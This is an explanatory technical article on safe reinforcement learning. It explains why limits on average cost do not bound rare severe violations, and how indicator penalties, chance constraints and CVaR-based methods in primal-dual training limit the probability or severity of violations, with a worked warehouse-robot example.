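# Why mean cost does not reveal tail risk, and how penalties can limit the probability or the severity of violations

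## The constrained learner and the vocabulary of tail risk

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program reads the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A warehouse robot, for example, might receive one point for each parcel it delivers. A complete run of the task is called an episode. The policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, usually with some randomness. Training changes the policy to make the average total reward per episode as large as possible.

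Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking separately from the reward. For the robot, it could be the dollar value of damage to shelves and goods. The usual safety requirement limits the average cost. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this is a weak notion of safety because a distribution's mean does not determine its tail (the rare, high-cost outcomes). They proposed changing the training penalty to limit the probability or the severity of violations. They wrote about multi-agent learning for power systems, where the energy controllers of separate buildings can together push a shared network's voltage out of its safe range. The risk measures they used are older and come from operations research and finance.

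### A limit on the average

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, a model that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the program got there. "Constrained" means that the designer sets a budget δ and poses the problem

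maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ δ

where E is the expectation, the average over every way an episode could go under the policy. The second half is the mean-cost constraint. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of them far stricter (one demands that the cost stay under its limit at every step with probability 1), and they describe this one as among the most popular. Part of the appeal is bookkeeping: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the machinery for one handles the other.

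Researchers still evaluate policies by their mean cost. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their policies met the mean-cost budget in all six test settings.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, say half a point per dollar of damage, and set no constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) explains that no straightforward relation connects the penalty to the damage the finished policy does, so finding the right penalty means training repeatedly. A limit of "at most ten dollars per episode" is much easier to specify because it is expressed in the damage the designer cares about.

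### The primal-dual method

The price does not go away, however. The most common way to solve the constrained problem, according to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), is the primal-dual method, in which training adjusts the price as it goes. The price is the multiplier λ. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to λ, and the method alternates between them:

1. Subtract λ times the penalty from the reward at every step. In the standard version the penalty is simply the cost.
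2. Improve the policy for a while on this adjusted reward, as if it were an ordinary one.
3. Run the policy and measure its average penalty per episode.
4. Change λ by a small step size times (measured average − δ), reset it to zero if it has gone negative, and return to the first step.

Suppose the robot's damage budget is 10 dollars per episode, λ starts at 0.50 points per dollar, and the step size is 0.02. The first batch of episodes averages 14 dollars of damage, four over budget, so λ rises by 0.08 to 0.58. The next batch averages 11 dollars, and λ rises to 0.60. At this penalty, a slower route through the aisles scores better, so the average drops to 8 dollars and λ falls to 0.56.

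Altman (1998) studied the mathematics of this approach in an operations-research journal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimal value of λ a shadow price, which is roughly the extra reward available if the designer relaxed the budget by one dollar. The survey identifies PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant version in practice. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular rule for the second step that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

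The fourth step raises λ if the average penalty is above δ, and lowers it if the average is below δ and λ is positive. The loop can therefore settle only where the average penalty equals δ, or where it is below δ and λ is already zero because the constraint isn't binding. In both cases, the expected penalty is within budget.

Tabas and colleagues give this argument with the cost as the penalty, but it holds for any bounded penalty. The method brings the expected value of the penalty down to its limit, so the designer's choice of penalty determines what the method guarantees. If the penalty is the cost itself, the method limits mean cost. If the penalty is 1 when the cost exceeds a threshold *a* and 0 otherwise, the method limits the probability of a violation. If the penalty is the excess over *a*, the method limits the average excess, which in turn caps the average of the worst outcomes.

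A stable point is useful only if training reaches it, and the theory is fairly encouraging. For any fixed λ, the best achievable adjusted reward plus λδ is at least as high as the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest such sum, over all λ, and that best reward. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero, even though the problem isn't convex, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). So, in principle, replacing the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ loses no reward.

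*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that some primal-dual guarantees cover only a policy drawn at random from those produced during training, so the constraint holds on average over the draw, but the last policy might violate it. The multiplier λ also tends to oscillate, because it accumulates past overshoots and so reacts late. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single λ. One remedy is to update λ with a PID controller, a method from engineering that responds to the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated error.

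Solving for λ exactly in each round, instead of adjusting it gradually, doesn't help. With the policy held fixed, the objective is linear in λ, so the exact answer is either zero or the largest value allowed. Yu and colleagues call this jump "bang-bang". Tabas and colleagues cap λ in their algorithm, and at the cap the resting-place argument fails. The average penalty can stay above δ indefinitely because λ can't increase any further.

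### Discounting and the occupation measure

Most of these algorithms compute total cost as a discounted sum. They multiply the cost at step t (counting from zero) by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later costs count for less. Multiplying the sum by (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, which turns the sum into a weighted average. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

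The occupation measure is the distribution of states that a policy visits, with steps weighted in the same way. Suppose the robot is in a cluttered aisle at step 1 in half of all episodes, and at no other time. The aisle's share of the occupation measure is then 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. If a step in the aisle does 100 dollars of damage and no other step does any, the average cost under the occupation measure is 4.5 dollars. Averaging over episodes gives the same answer, because half of them contribute 0.09 × 100 = 9 dollars and the other half contribute nothing.

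If the aisle is at step 20 instead, the weight there is 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012. The aisle's share shrinks to 0.006, and the average cost falls to 61 cents. The damage is as severe and as probable as before, but it adds only about a seventh as much to the average cost.

In general, the expected discounted sum equals an average over the occupation measure. Paternain and colleagues derive this identity for bounded rewards and use it in their zero-gap proof. Any blend of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy, and expected reward and cost are both linear in the measure. Together, these facts supply the convexity that the original problem lacks. Tabas and colleagues apply the identity to a penalty that is a 0-or-1 flag. The flag's expected discounted sum is a probability under the occupation measure, so a constraint on the sum is a constraint on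 risk.

However, the statement concerns the near term. Tabas and colleagues show that as γ approaches 0, the occupation measure shrinks to the distribution of starting states, and as γ approaches 1, it approaches the long-run distribution, where one exists. For values of γ in between, a common measure is the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This horizon is only a rough cutoff, because roughly 1/e of the total weight, a bit over a third, lies beyond it.

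Two conversions help when comparing papers. Paternain and colleagues constrain the discounted sum without the factor (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 in their form equals a budget of 0.25 on the weighted average. When episodes stop after a last step T, the weights sum to less than 1 and must be divided by 1 − γᵀ⁺¹ to form a probability distribution.

### Cost per step and cost per episode

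The occupation measure describes single steps. The fraction of steps that go badly can differ greatly from the fraction of the robot's episodes that do.

If two policies each run for 100 episodes of 50 steps, and 100 of each policy's 5,000 steps are unsafe, both satisfy a 2% limit on unsafe steps (ignoring discounting). But if one policy's unsafe steps fall in just five episodes, with 20 in each, only 5% of its episodes contain an unsafe step, while every episode contains one if the other policy's are spread one to an episode. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish the expected count of unsafe steps from the probability that at least one step in an episode is unsafe. The probability can never exceed the expected count, which is 1 per episode for both policies here, so limiting the count also limits the probability, though often very loosely.

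The size of a violation also depends on whether the threshold applies to a whole episode or a single step. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to the discounted sum of costs over an episode, while Tabas and colleagues apply it to the cost at each step. A hundred small scrapes could together exceed an episode limit without any one step exceeding a step limit. The symbol C can stand for either kind of cost with little change to the algebra, but a guarantee on one does not carry over to the other, so the meaning of any safety claim in this literature depends on which kind it covers.

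### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has standard terms for the costly end of a distribution, which a sorted list can illustrate. Suppose the robot runs for 100 episodes, which we sort from least to most total damage. The 90th episode costs 12 dollars, and the last ten cost 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30, 40 and 100 dollars. Let q be the share of worst outcomes we examine, here 0.1.

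Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost level that outcomes exceed with probability at most q. Ten episodes in a hundred cost more than 12 dollars, and at least eleven would exceed any lower level, so the VaR at q = 0.1 is 12 dollars.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share q of episodes. If that share contains ten episodes that cost 300 dollars in total, the CVaR is 30 dollars.

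If the last episode cost 1,000 dollars instead of 100, the VaR would still be 12, because the number of episodes above 12 wouldn't change. The CVaR would rise from 30 to 120. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out that, in general, the largest loss beyond VaR can increase greatly without changing VaR. They consider this a strength or a weakness depending on how well one can estimate the extreme losses.

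Sometimes the cutoff falls in the middle of an outcome, as it does with q = 0.025, where the worst share of the original list is two and a half episodes. Sarykalin and colleagues split the boundary outcome. They count the $100 and $40 costs in full and half of the $30 cost, then divide the $155 total by 2.5 to get a CVaR of $62. With only a hundred episodes, this split can change the CVaR considerably.

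The term CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who wanted to build investment portfolios with a low risk of high losses. Their paper, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, notes that stochastic programming already had similar measures, and that CVaR is also called mean shortfall and tail VaR. Another common name is "expected shortfall". They label the cut by the share of outcomes *below* it, so their 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to a q of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Tabas and colleagues follow the same convention.

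A ceiling on VaR is what engineers call a chance constraint. Requiring the VaR at q = 0.1 to be at most 12 dollars means that no more than 10% of episodes may cost over 12 dollars. The same ceiling on CVaR is stricter. CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is never lower than the cost at which that tenth begins, so any policy with a CVaR of at most 12 dollars also has a VaR of at most 12 dollars. The robot has a VaR of 12 dollars and a CVaR of 30 dollars, so it meets the ceiling on VaR but not the one on CVaR.

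## What the mean of a cost says about its tail

Suppose the warehouse robot could follow any of three policies, each of which does 5 dollars of damage per episode on average.

- Policy A scrapes the same guard rail every time and always costs 5 dollars.
- Policy B costs nothing with probability 0.8 and breaks a 25-dollar crate with probability 0.2.
- Policy C costs nothing with probability 0.995 and topples a shelf, at a cost of 1,000 dollars, with probability 0.005.

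The worst tenth of episodes averages 5 dollars under A, 25 under B and 50 under C. (Under C, one in twenty of those worst episodes costs 1,000 dollars and the rest cost nothing.)

The standard primal-dual method treats the three policies alike. If the mean budget is 10 dollars, each policy averages 5 dollars under it, so λ falls by the same amount. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that this holds for any policies with equal means, however their costs are distributed. Each policy also loses 5λ points of reward on average, so only the original reward separates them. If driving fast past the shelf saves a little time, policy C earns more and training favours it. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *WCSAC* that, among policies that meet a mean limit, the method picks the one with the higher reward even if its costs vary much more.

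The discussion so far uses true means, but training has to estimate them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that expected cost can only be measured from a finite number of episodes. A batch of 100 episodes under policy C contains no toppled shelf about 61% of the time. The measured average is then zero, and λ falls further than it would under A.

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

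A mean does restrict the tail when costs can't be negative. Markov's inequality states that, for any cost level x above zero,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ mean / x

To see why, we can replace every cost below x with zero and every cost of x or more with x. This cannot raise the average, and the new average is x × P(C ≥ x).

If the mean cost is 5 dollars, at most 20% of episodes can cost 25 dollars or more, and at most 0.5% can cost 1,000 dollars or more. Policy B reaches the 20% limit and policy C reaches the 0.5% limit, so tightening the inequality requires knowing more about the costs than their mean.

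A similar argument works for CVaR. The worst share q of episodes contributes q × CVaR to the mean, and the other episodes contribute at least zero. Therefore

CVaR ≤ mean / q

CVaR is also never below the mean. So if the mean is 5 dollars, the average of the worst tenth is between 5 and 50 dollars. Policy A is at the bottom of that range and policy C is at the top.

If a designer can limit only the mean but wants the worst tenth of episodes to average at most 25 dollars, the limit has to be 2.5 dollars. This works, but it rules out acceptable policies. Policies A and B both exceed a mean of 2.5 dollars, although their worst tenths average only 5 and 25 dollars. Holding the worst hundredth of episodes to the same 25-dollar average requires a mean limit of 25 cents. A stricter mean limit is sometimes practical. Tetteh and Fleming trained primal-dual methods with lower mean targets on simulated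 locomotion tasks and got the worst tenth within budget, though they ran each setting only once.

Markov's inequality is least useful near the budget. A policy can meet a mean limit of 5 dollars even if almost every episode exceeds 5 dollars, for example by costing 5.01 dollars in 99.8% of episodes and nothing in the rest.

Some papers also prove that a limit on mean cost holds "with high probability", which readers can easily mistake for a statement about the tail. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability, every policy it runs during learning meets the limit on expected cost. That probability is over the randomness of learning. Under any given policy, the cost of a single episode can still far exceed the limit.

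### How far trained policies stray from their average

Yang and colleagues warned in 2021 that individual episodes may exceed a mean limit with high probability, and they gave a two-step example. At each step the program either moves, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or stays put, which has no reward or cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. The primal-dual method produces a policy that moves about 90% of the time, so its mean cost is about 1.8, which is within the limit. But the policy moves at both steps in about 81% of episodes (0.9 × 0.9), and each of those episodes costs 2, which exceeds the limit.

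The excess in that example is tiny, but in their experiments the violations were rarer and much larger. A simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for each step inside it and a mean limit of 15 per episode. They trained one policy with SAC-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method based on soft actor-critic (SAC). Over 300 test episodes, its cost averaged 14.3, just within the limit, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. Because costs can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most 143 when the overall mean is 14.3. Those 30 episodes accounted for about 99% of the total cost.

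Plain SAC, which ignored the cost, averaged 21.7 and broke the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged only 56.5. The policy trained with the constraint had a mean cost a third lower, but its worst tenth averaged two and a half times as much. I would not read too much into the size of that gap, since the 300 episodes came from three training runs and one bad run could account for most of it.

 

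Across two algorithms and eight tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst tenth averaged between about 1 and 10 times the mean, which is almost the whole range the bound allows. The highest ratio came from a policy with a mean cost of 20, within its budget of 25, whose worst tenth averaged 204. They print this ratio as 10.2, which must be a rounding effect, because costs in these tasks are never negative and the ratio therefore cannot exceed 10. In a separate test of five standard algorithms, they found worst-tenth averages of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although most of those policies also broke the mean limit.

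A lower mean cost doesn't imply fewer violations. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the one with the lower mean cost went over its budget more often.

Kim, Cho and colleagues explain in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that limits on mean cost are convenient because mean cost satisfies the Bellman equation. In this equation, the expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next step plus the discounted expected cost from the state that follows. CVaR has no equally simple equation, because whether an episode falls in the worst tenth depends on the costs it has already accumulated, which the current state may not record.

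### When the mean is enough

If a cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of a violation, so limiting the mean limits that probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a cost of this kind. The program incurs a cost of 1 when it enters an unsafe state and no cost afterwards, so an episode's total is either 0 or 1.

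With discounting, the paper proves that the expected discounted cost equals the probability that a violation has happened by step h, averaged over all h with weights (1 − γ)γʰ. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 on this cost therefore allows a 1% chance of a violation over a random horizon that averages about a hundred steps.

The equality depends on applying the cost only once per episode. The tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used also flag unsafe steps, but they add up the flags over as many as 1,000 steps. An episode's cost can then reach the hundreds, so the mean cost is no longer a probability.

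The mean is also enough when the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, because an average of zero then means that a positive cost has probability zero. Wachi and colleagues list a much stricter constraint, which requires an episode's total cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. At a limit of zero, that constraint is equivalent to the mean constraint. At a limit of 5 dollars they differ, because policy A satisfies both while B and C satisfy only the mean constraint.

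A zero limit makes training awkward, though, because the measured average can never be below zero, so the update can raise λ but never lower it. No policy can stay strictly below the limit either, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies.

### Costs that can be negative

Many costs measure how far a quantity is from its safe limit, and they are negative on the safe side. Tabas and colleagues define a state as safe when C ≤ 0, so their limit on the mean cost is zero. Safe steps can therefore offset unsafe ones. If 95% of steps cost −1 and 5% cost +19, the mean is zero and the policy meets the limit, even though some steps are badly unsafe.

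Unsafe steps can even be the norm. A cost of +1 on 99% of steps and −99 on the remaining 1% also averages zero.

Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly to such costs, but a version of it survives if the cost has a known minimum of −m. Adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, and the inequality becomes

P(C ≥ x) ≤ (mean + m) / (x + m)

This gives 5% for the policy with costs of −1 and +19, and 99% for the policy with costs of −99 and +1. Both policies attain their bounds. The guarantee weakens as the possible credit for safe behaviour grows, and without a minimum cost there is no guarantee. Tabas and colleagues' objection to mean limits is therefore strongest for signed costs like theirs.

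Discounting lets an early credit offset an even larger cost later. With γ = 0.9, a credit of 1 at step 0 offsets a cost of about 8.2 at step 20.

The same problem arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on scores that predict human judgements of its responses. The "safe" version uses one score for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, and limits the average cost. Safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

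The offset looks especially odd given how developers fit these costs. Part of the training treats the cost as the log-odds that an annotator would label the response unsafe, so a cost of +5 corresponds to a probability of about 99.3%, a cost of −5 to about 0.7%, and a cost of −10 to less than 0.01%. Moving a safe response from −5 to −10 therefore makes almost no practical difference, yet in the mean it offsets a response with a cost of +5, which annotators would almost certainly call unsafe.

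Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer. When they replaced each negative cost with zero, so that safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones in the average, the number of unsafe responses fell.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe limits on average cost as still typical, but object that this single statistic can miss rare catastrophes. They instead compare the model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions this approach and another that replaces the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee.

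### What the variance adds

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 for policy A, 100 for B and 4,975 for C, so it separates three policies that the mean can't. Cantelli's inequality turns it into a limit on the upper tail. For any t above zero,

P(C ≥ mean + t) ≤ variance / (variance + t²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a square. Let D = C − mean, and choose any u ≥ 0. Whenever D ≥ t, the square (D + u)² is at least (t + u)². The mean of (D + u)² is the variance plus u², so Markov's inequality gives

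P(D ≥ t) ≤ (variance + u²) / (t + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = variance / t, and substituting that value produces Cantelli's inequality.

For policy B, a cost of 25 dollars is 20 above the mean, so the bound is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. This equals both B's true probability and the bound from Markov's inequality. For a policy with the same mean but a variance of 25, the bound would be about 6%.

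Using the variance doesn't always give a tighter bound. Policy C has a 0.5% probability of costing 25 dollars or more, but Markov's bound on that probability is 20% and Cantelli's is 93%. For a threshold x, Cantelli's bound is tighter than Markov's only when the variance is below mean × (x − mean), which is 100 here. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which builds a training method on Cantelli's inequality, notes that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter for costs that may take any real value. Markov's bound is tighter for policy C because it uses the additional fact that costs aren't negative.

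Even a small variance does not limit the size of the worst outcome. Suppose a policy costs 4 dollars in 100 episodes out of 101 and 105 dollars in the other. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 100, the same as policy B's, but its worst episode costs more than four times as much as B's. Another policy with the same mean and variance costs 4.90 dollars in 10,000 episodes out of 10,001 and 1,005 dollars in the other. The worst cost can be arbitrarily large, although larger costs have to become rarer much faster than they would under a limit on the mean alone.

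The two moments do cap CVaR. Setting Cantelli's bound equal to q and solving for the cost level gives

mean + √(variance × (1 − q) / q)

This is the highest VaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* cites a result that the highest CVaR is the same. With B's mean and variance and q = 0.1, the cap is 35 dollars. The cap from the mean alone was 50 dollars, and B's actual CVaR is 25 dollars.

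Getting a sharper answer from the mean and variance alone requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Yang and colleagues assumed a Gaussian, or bell curve, which makes CVaR easy to compute. But a Gaussian with B's mean and variance gives a 2.3% probability of a cost of 25 dollars or more, when the true probability is 20%.

The error can be far larger in trained policies. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a simulated walking robot whose cost limit was about 6.1 standard deviations above its mean cost (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If the costs were Gaussian, the robot would violate the limit about once in a billion episodes. It violated the limit in about 0.2% of episodes, roughly two million times as often. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, gives an upper bound of 2.6% at that distance.

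## Indicator penalties, which limit how often violations happen

Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities often give only a loose limit on the probability of a violation. An indicator penalty limits that probability directly. The penalty, I[C ≥ a], equals 1 when the cost C reaches the threshold a and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a violation. With a threshold of 25 dollars, the average penalty is 0 for policy A, 0.2 for policy B and 0.005 for policy C, although all three have the same mean cost.

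### From a mean to a probability

Tabas and colleagues change one term in the primal-dual method, replacing the cost in the penalty with I[C ≥ a] − δ. They give a short proof that this limits the probability of a violation. Let pₜ be the probability that the cost at step t is at least a.

1. The indicator at step t is 1 with probability pₜ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 × pₜ + 0 × (1 − pₜ) = pₜ.
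2. The discounted average of the indicators gives step t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ, so its mean is the sum of (1 − γ)γᵗpₜ over all steps.
3. The occupation measure uses the same weights. The sum is therefore the probability that a state drawn from the occupation measure costs at least a.
4. The weights add up to 1, so subtracting δ at every step lowers the discounted average by exactly δ. Once the primal-dual method has brought the mean penalty down to zero or below, the probability in line 3 satisfies

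P(C ≥ a) ≤ δ

The first three lines are equalities, so the limit has none of the slack in Markov's inequality. It also works for costs that can be negative. With a threshold of 0.5, the policy that costs +1 on 99% of steps and −99 on the rest has a mean cost of zero but an average indicator of 0.99. Tabas and colleagues assume that costs are bounded, but this proof doesn't need that assumption because an indicator always lies between 0 and 1.

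Subtracting δ brings back a little of the offsetting that made signed costs unreliable. With δ = 0.01, a violating step has a penalty of 0.99 and a safe step has a penalty of −0.01, so 99 safe steps cancel one violation. This is harmless here because one violation in 100 steps is exactly the 1% limit, and a very safe step offsets no more than a barely safe one. The offset can still distort training if the policy influences how long an episode lasts, because each extra safe step then adds λδ to the adjusted reward. Using δ only to update λ, and leaving it out of the adjusted reward, avoids this.

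Tabas and colleagues count a cost equal to the threshold a as a violation, while under the definition of VaR, only costs above the cutoff count. The difference matters when costs often equal the threshold exactly, as can happen with round dollar amounts.

Tabas and colleagues tested the penalty on two simulated agents, each heading for a landmark. The agents could not both reach their landmarks without violating a joint safety constraint. With a and δ set to 0.1, the indicator penalty led to a safe policy sooner than the raw cost did across five training runs.

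### Where the idea came from

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints to operations research in the late 1950s. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) brought this kind of constraint into reinforcement learning in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state" and looked for the policy with the highest reward among those whose risk stayed below a chosen limit.

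The main test was controlling a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The outflow had to stay close to a set value, while the tank's level and concentrations had to stay within given ranges with a specified probability. Engineers had already solved a version of this problem as a chance-constrained program by assuming Gaussian inflows and linear dynamics. The learning algorithm needed neither assumption, but it was not guaranteed to converge.

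Geibel and Wysotzki rejected a fixed penalty for entering an error state, partly because it leaves the remaining risk unknown. They also thought it inappropriate to combine the cost of an explosion with a chemical plant's yield when human lives were at stake. Limiting the variance of the reward would not have helped, because in one of their tasks the policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than the one that did the same for the goal.

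### Which probability the penalty limits

The guarantee of Tabas and colleagues applies to the discounted share of steps with a violation. The probability that an episode contains at least one violation can be much higher than this share.

To see the difference, suppose that after every step the robot's run ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot is doing. The run stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is also the weight of step t in the occupation measure. The limit δ therefore applies to the probability that the robot is in violation *when the run stops*.

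The run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, which is 1/(1 − γ) times the step's weight in the discounted share. The expected number of violating steps before the run stops is therefore the discounted share divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of δ = 0.001 on the discounted share, this number can be as high as 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. If no run contains more than one violating step, the limit therefore allows violations in up to one run in ten.

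*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives (1 − γ)γᵗ as the probability that a run of random length reaches step t. This is actually the probability that the run stops at step t. The probability of reaching step t is γᵗ, which is 100 times larger when γ = 0.99. The paper's main theorems don't depend on this error.

Discounting also makes the limit much looser for late violations. With the same γ and δ, a one-step violation can happen in at most 10% of episodes at step 0 and at most 27% at step 100. From step 230 on, a one-step violation can happen in every episode. A violation that happens at step 500 in every episode adds only 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00007, to the discounted share. A policy could be safe until step 688, violate the threshold at every step from then on, and still meet the limit of 0.001.

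### Limiting the probability per episode

Paternain and colleagues call a policy safe only if the *whole* run stays within a safe set with high probability. They describe a limit on the average share of unsafe steps as necessary for this but not sufficient, so they keep the per-step indicator and lower the limit. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and at most 5% of episodes may contain a violation. Their method then limits the expected number of violating steps per episode to 0.05, which is an average share of 0.05 / 50, or 0.1%.

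With discounting, every step up to step T has a weight of at least (1 − γ)γᵀ. Holding the probability of a violation by step T to a target ε therefore requires a budget of

δ = ε(1 − γ)γᵀ

For γ = 0.99, T = 500 and a target of 10%, the budget is about 0.0000066, roughly 150 times smaller than the 0.001 above. Paternain and colleagues' theorem assumes that some policy keeps its chance of *ever* leaving the safe set below this same number, which may be unrealistic for a noisy system. The tightened limit is also stricter than necessary when violations cluster, because an episode with twenty violating steps counts twenty times.

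Ending the episode at the first violation prevents double counting, because the total cost can then only be 0 or 1. Geibel and Wysotzki end episodes at error states and don't discount the cost, so the mean cost equals the probability of an error, however late the error occurs.

Reward and cost now have different discount factors, so a designer can't directly merge them into one adjusted reward. Wachi and colleagues note that this merge is possible when the discount factors are equal. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid the problem by estimating reward and risk separately and then weighting the estimates. The alternative is to divide the penalty at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount but multiplies the penalty at step 500 by about 150 when γ = 0.99.

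Ending the episode at a violation also ends the rewards. If the robot loses a point for every minute a parcel is late, a crash stops those losses, so training may favour an early crash over a long delay. If the episode has to continue after a violation, the designer can add a marker to the state that records whether one has already happened, and penalise only the first.

#### Putting the threshold on the episode's total cost

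A designer may care more about the total damage in an episode than the damage at any one step. Suppose the robot may do at most 12 dollars of damage per episode. A 5-dollar scrape is acceptable if the robot has done 2 dollars of damage so far, but causes a violation if it has already done 10. The robot's position alone doesn't determine whether the scrape causes a violation.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding the running cost to the state, so the policy can choose safer actions as the total approaches the limit. Wachi and colleagues describe an equivalent method that tracks the remaining budget. After each step, it subtracts the new cost and, if costs are discounted, divides the remainder by γ.

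In the version that Jiang and colleagues connect to a chance constraint, the penalty is λ(t + 1) at the step t where the total crosses the limit and λ at every later step, with each amount divided by γᵗ to cancel the discount. If a 100-step episode crosses the limit at step 40, the penalty is 41λ at that step and 59λ over the remaining steps. The penalties add up to 100λ wherever the crossing happens, so every violating episode is penalized equally.

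They prove that the best policy for a given λ earns the most reward of any policy that violates the limit no more often than it does. They also bound its violation rate. For example, suppose the best unconstrained policy earns 100 points per episode, the best policy that never violates the limit earns 80, and each violating episode incurs a penalty of 1,000 points. A policy that violates the limit in more than 2% of episodes loses more than 20 points on average to penalties, so it scores worse than the policy that never violates it. The optimum must therefore violate the limit in at most 2% of episodes. This assumes that training finds the optimum and that a policy with no violations exists.

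Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also limit the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. They write this limit as an equivalent ceiling on VaR and adjust λ according to how far VaR is from the threshold.

#### Requiring the whole episode to be safe

Even if the threshold applies to single steps, a designer can constrain the whole episode by giving each step a flag, 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it isn't, and multiplying the flags. The product is 1 only when every step is safe, so its mean is the probability of a fully safe episode. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) takes this probability as its goal.

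The product is hard to train on because it depends on every step of the episode, which makes estimates of how to improve the policy very noisy. Chen and Paternain therefore propose a compromise based on windows of consecutive steps, where a window is safe if every step in it is safe. If the expected number of unsafe windows per episode is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ. One-step windows give the tightened per-step limit, and a window as long as the episode gives the whole-episode probability.

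However, windows of intermediate length can be stricter than either extreme. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and only step 25 is unsafe. With one-step windows, one window is unsafe. With ten-step windows, ten overlapping windows contain step 25, so the same violation uses ten times as much of the budget. With a single 50-step window, the count is one again.

This matters less in their algorithm than in their theorem, because the algorithm uses the windows only to adjust the reward. It updates λ by checking whether *the entire episode* was safe and comparing the result with 1 − δ. Whatever the window length, λ can therefore settle only where the share of fully safe episodes is at least 1 − δ. The zero-gap theorem doesn't cover this case, because the policy responds to windows and λ to whole episodes, so the policy may earn less reward. On six simulated tasks with ball and car robots, Chen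 and Paternain report that a well-chosen window length gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than either extreme.

### Several constraints at once

Many systems have more than one safety constraint. The robot might have to limit its damage to shelves, its speed near people and its battery temperature. The simplest approach is to give each constraint its own indicator, threshold aⱼ, budget δⱼ and multiplier λⱼ. This separately limits the probability of violating each constraint.

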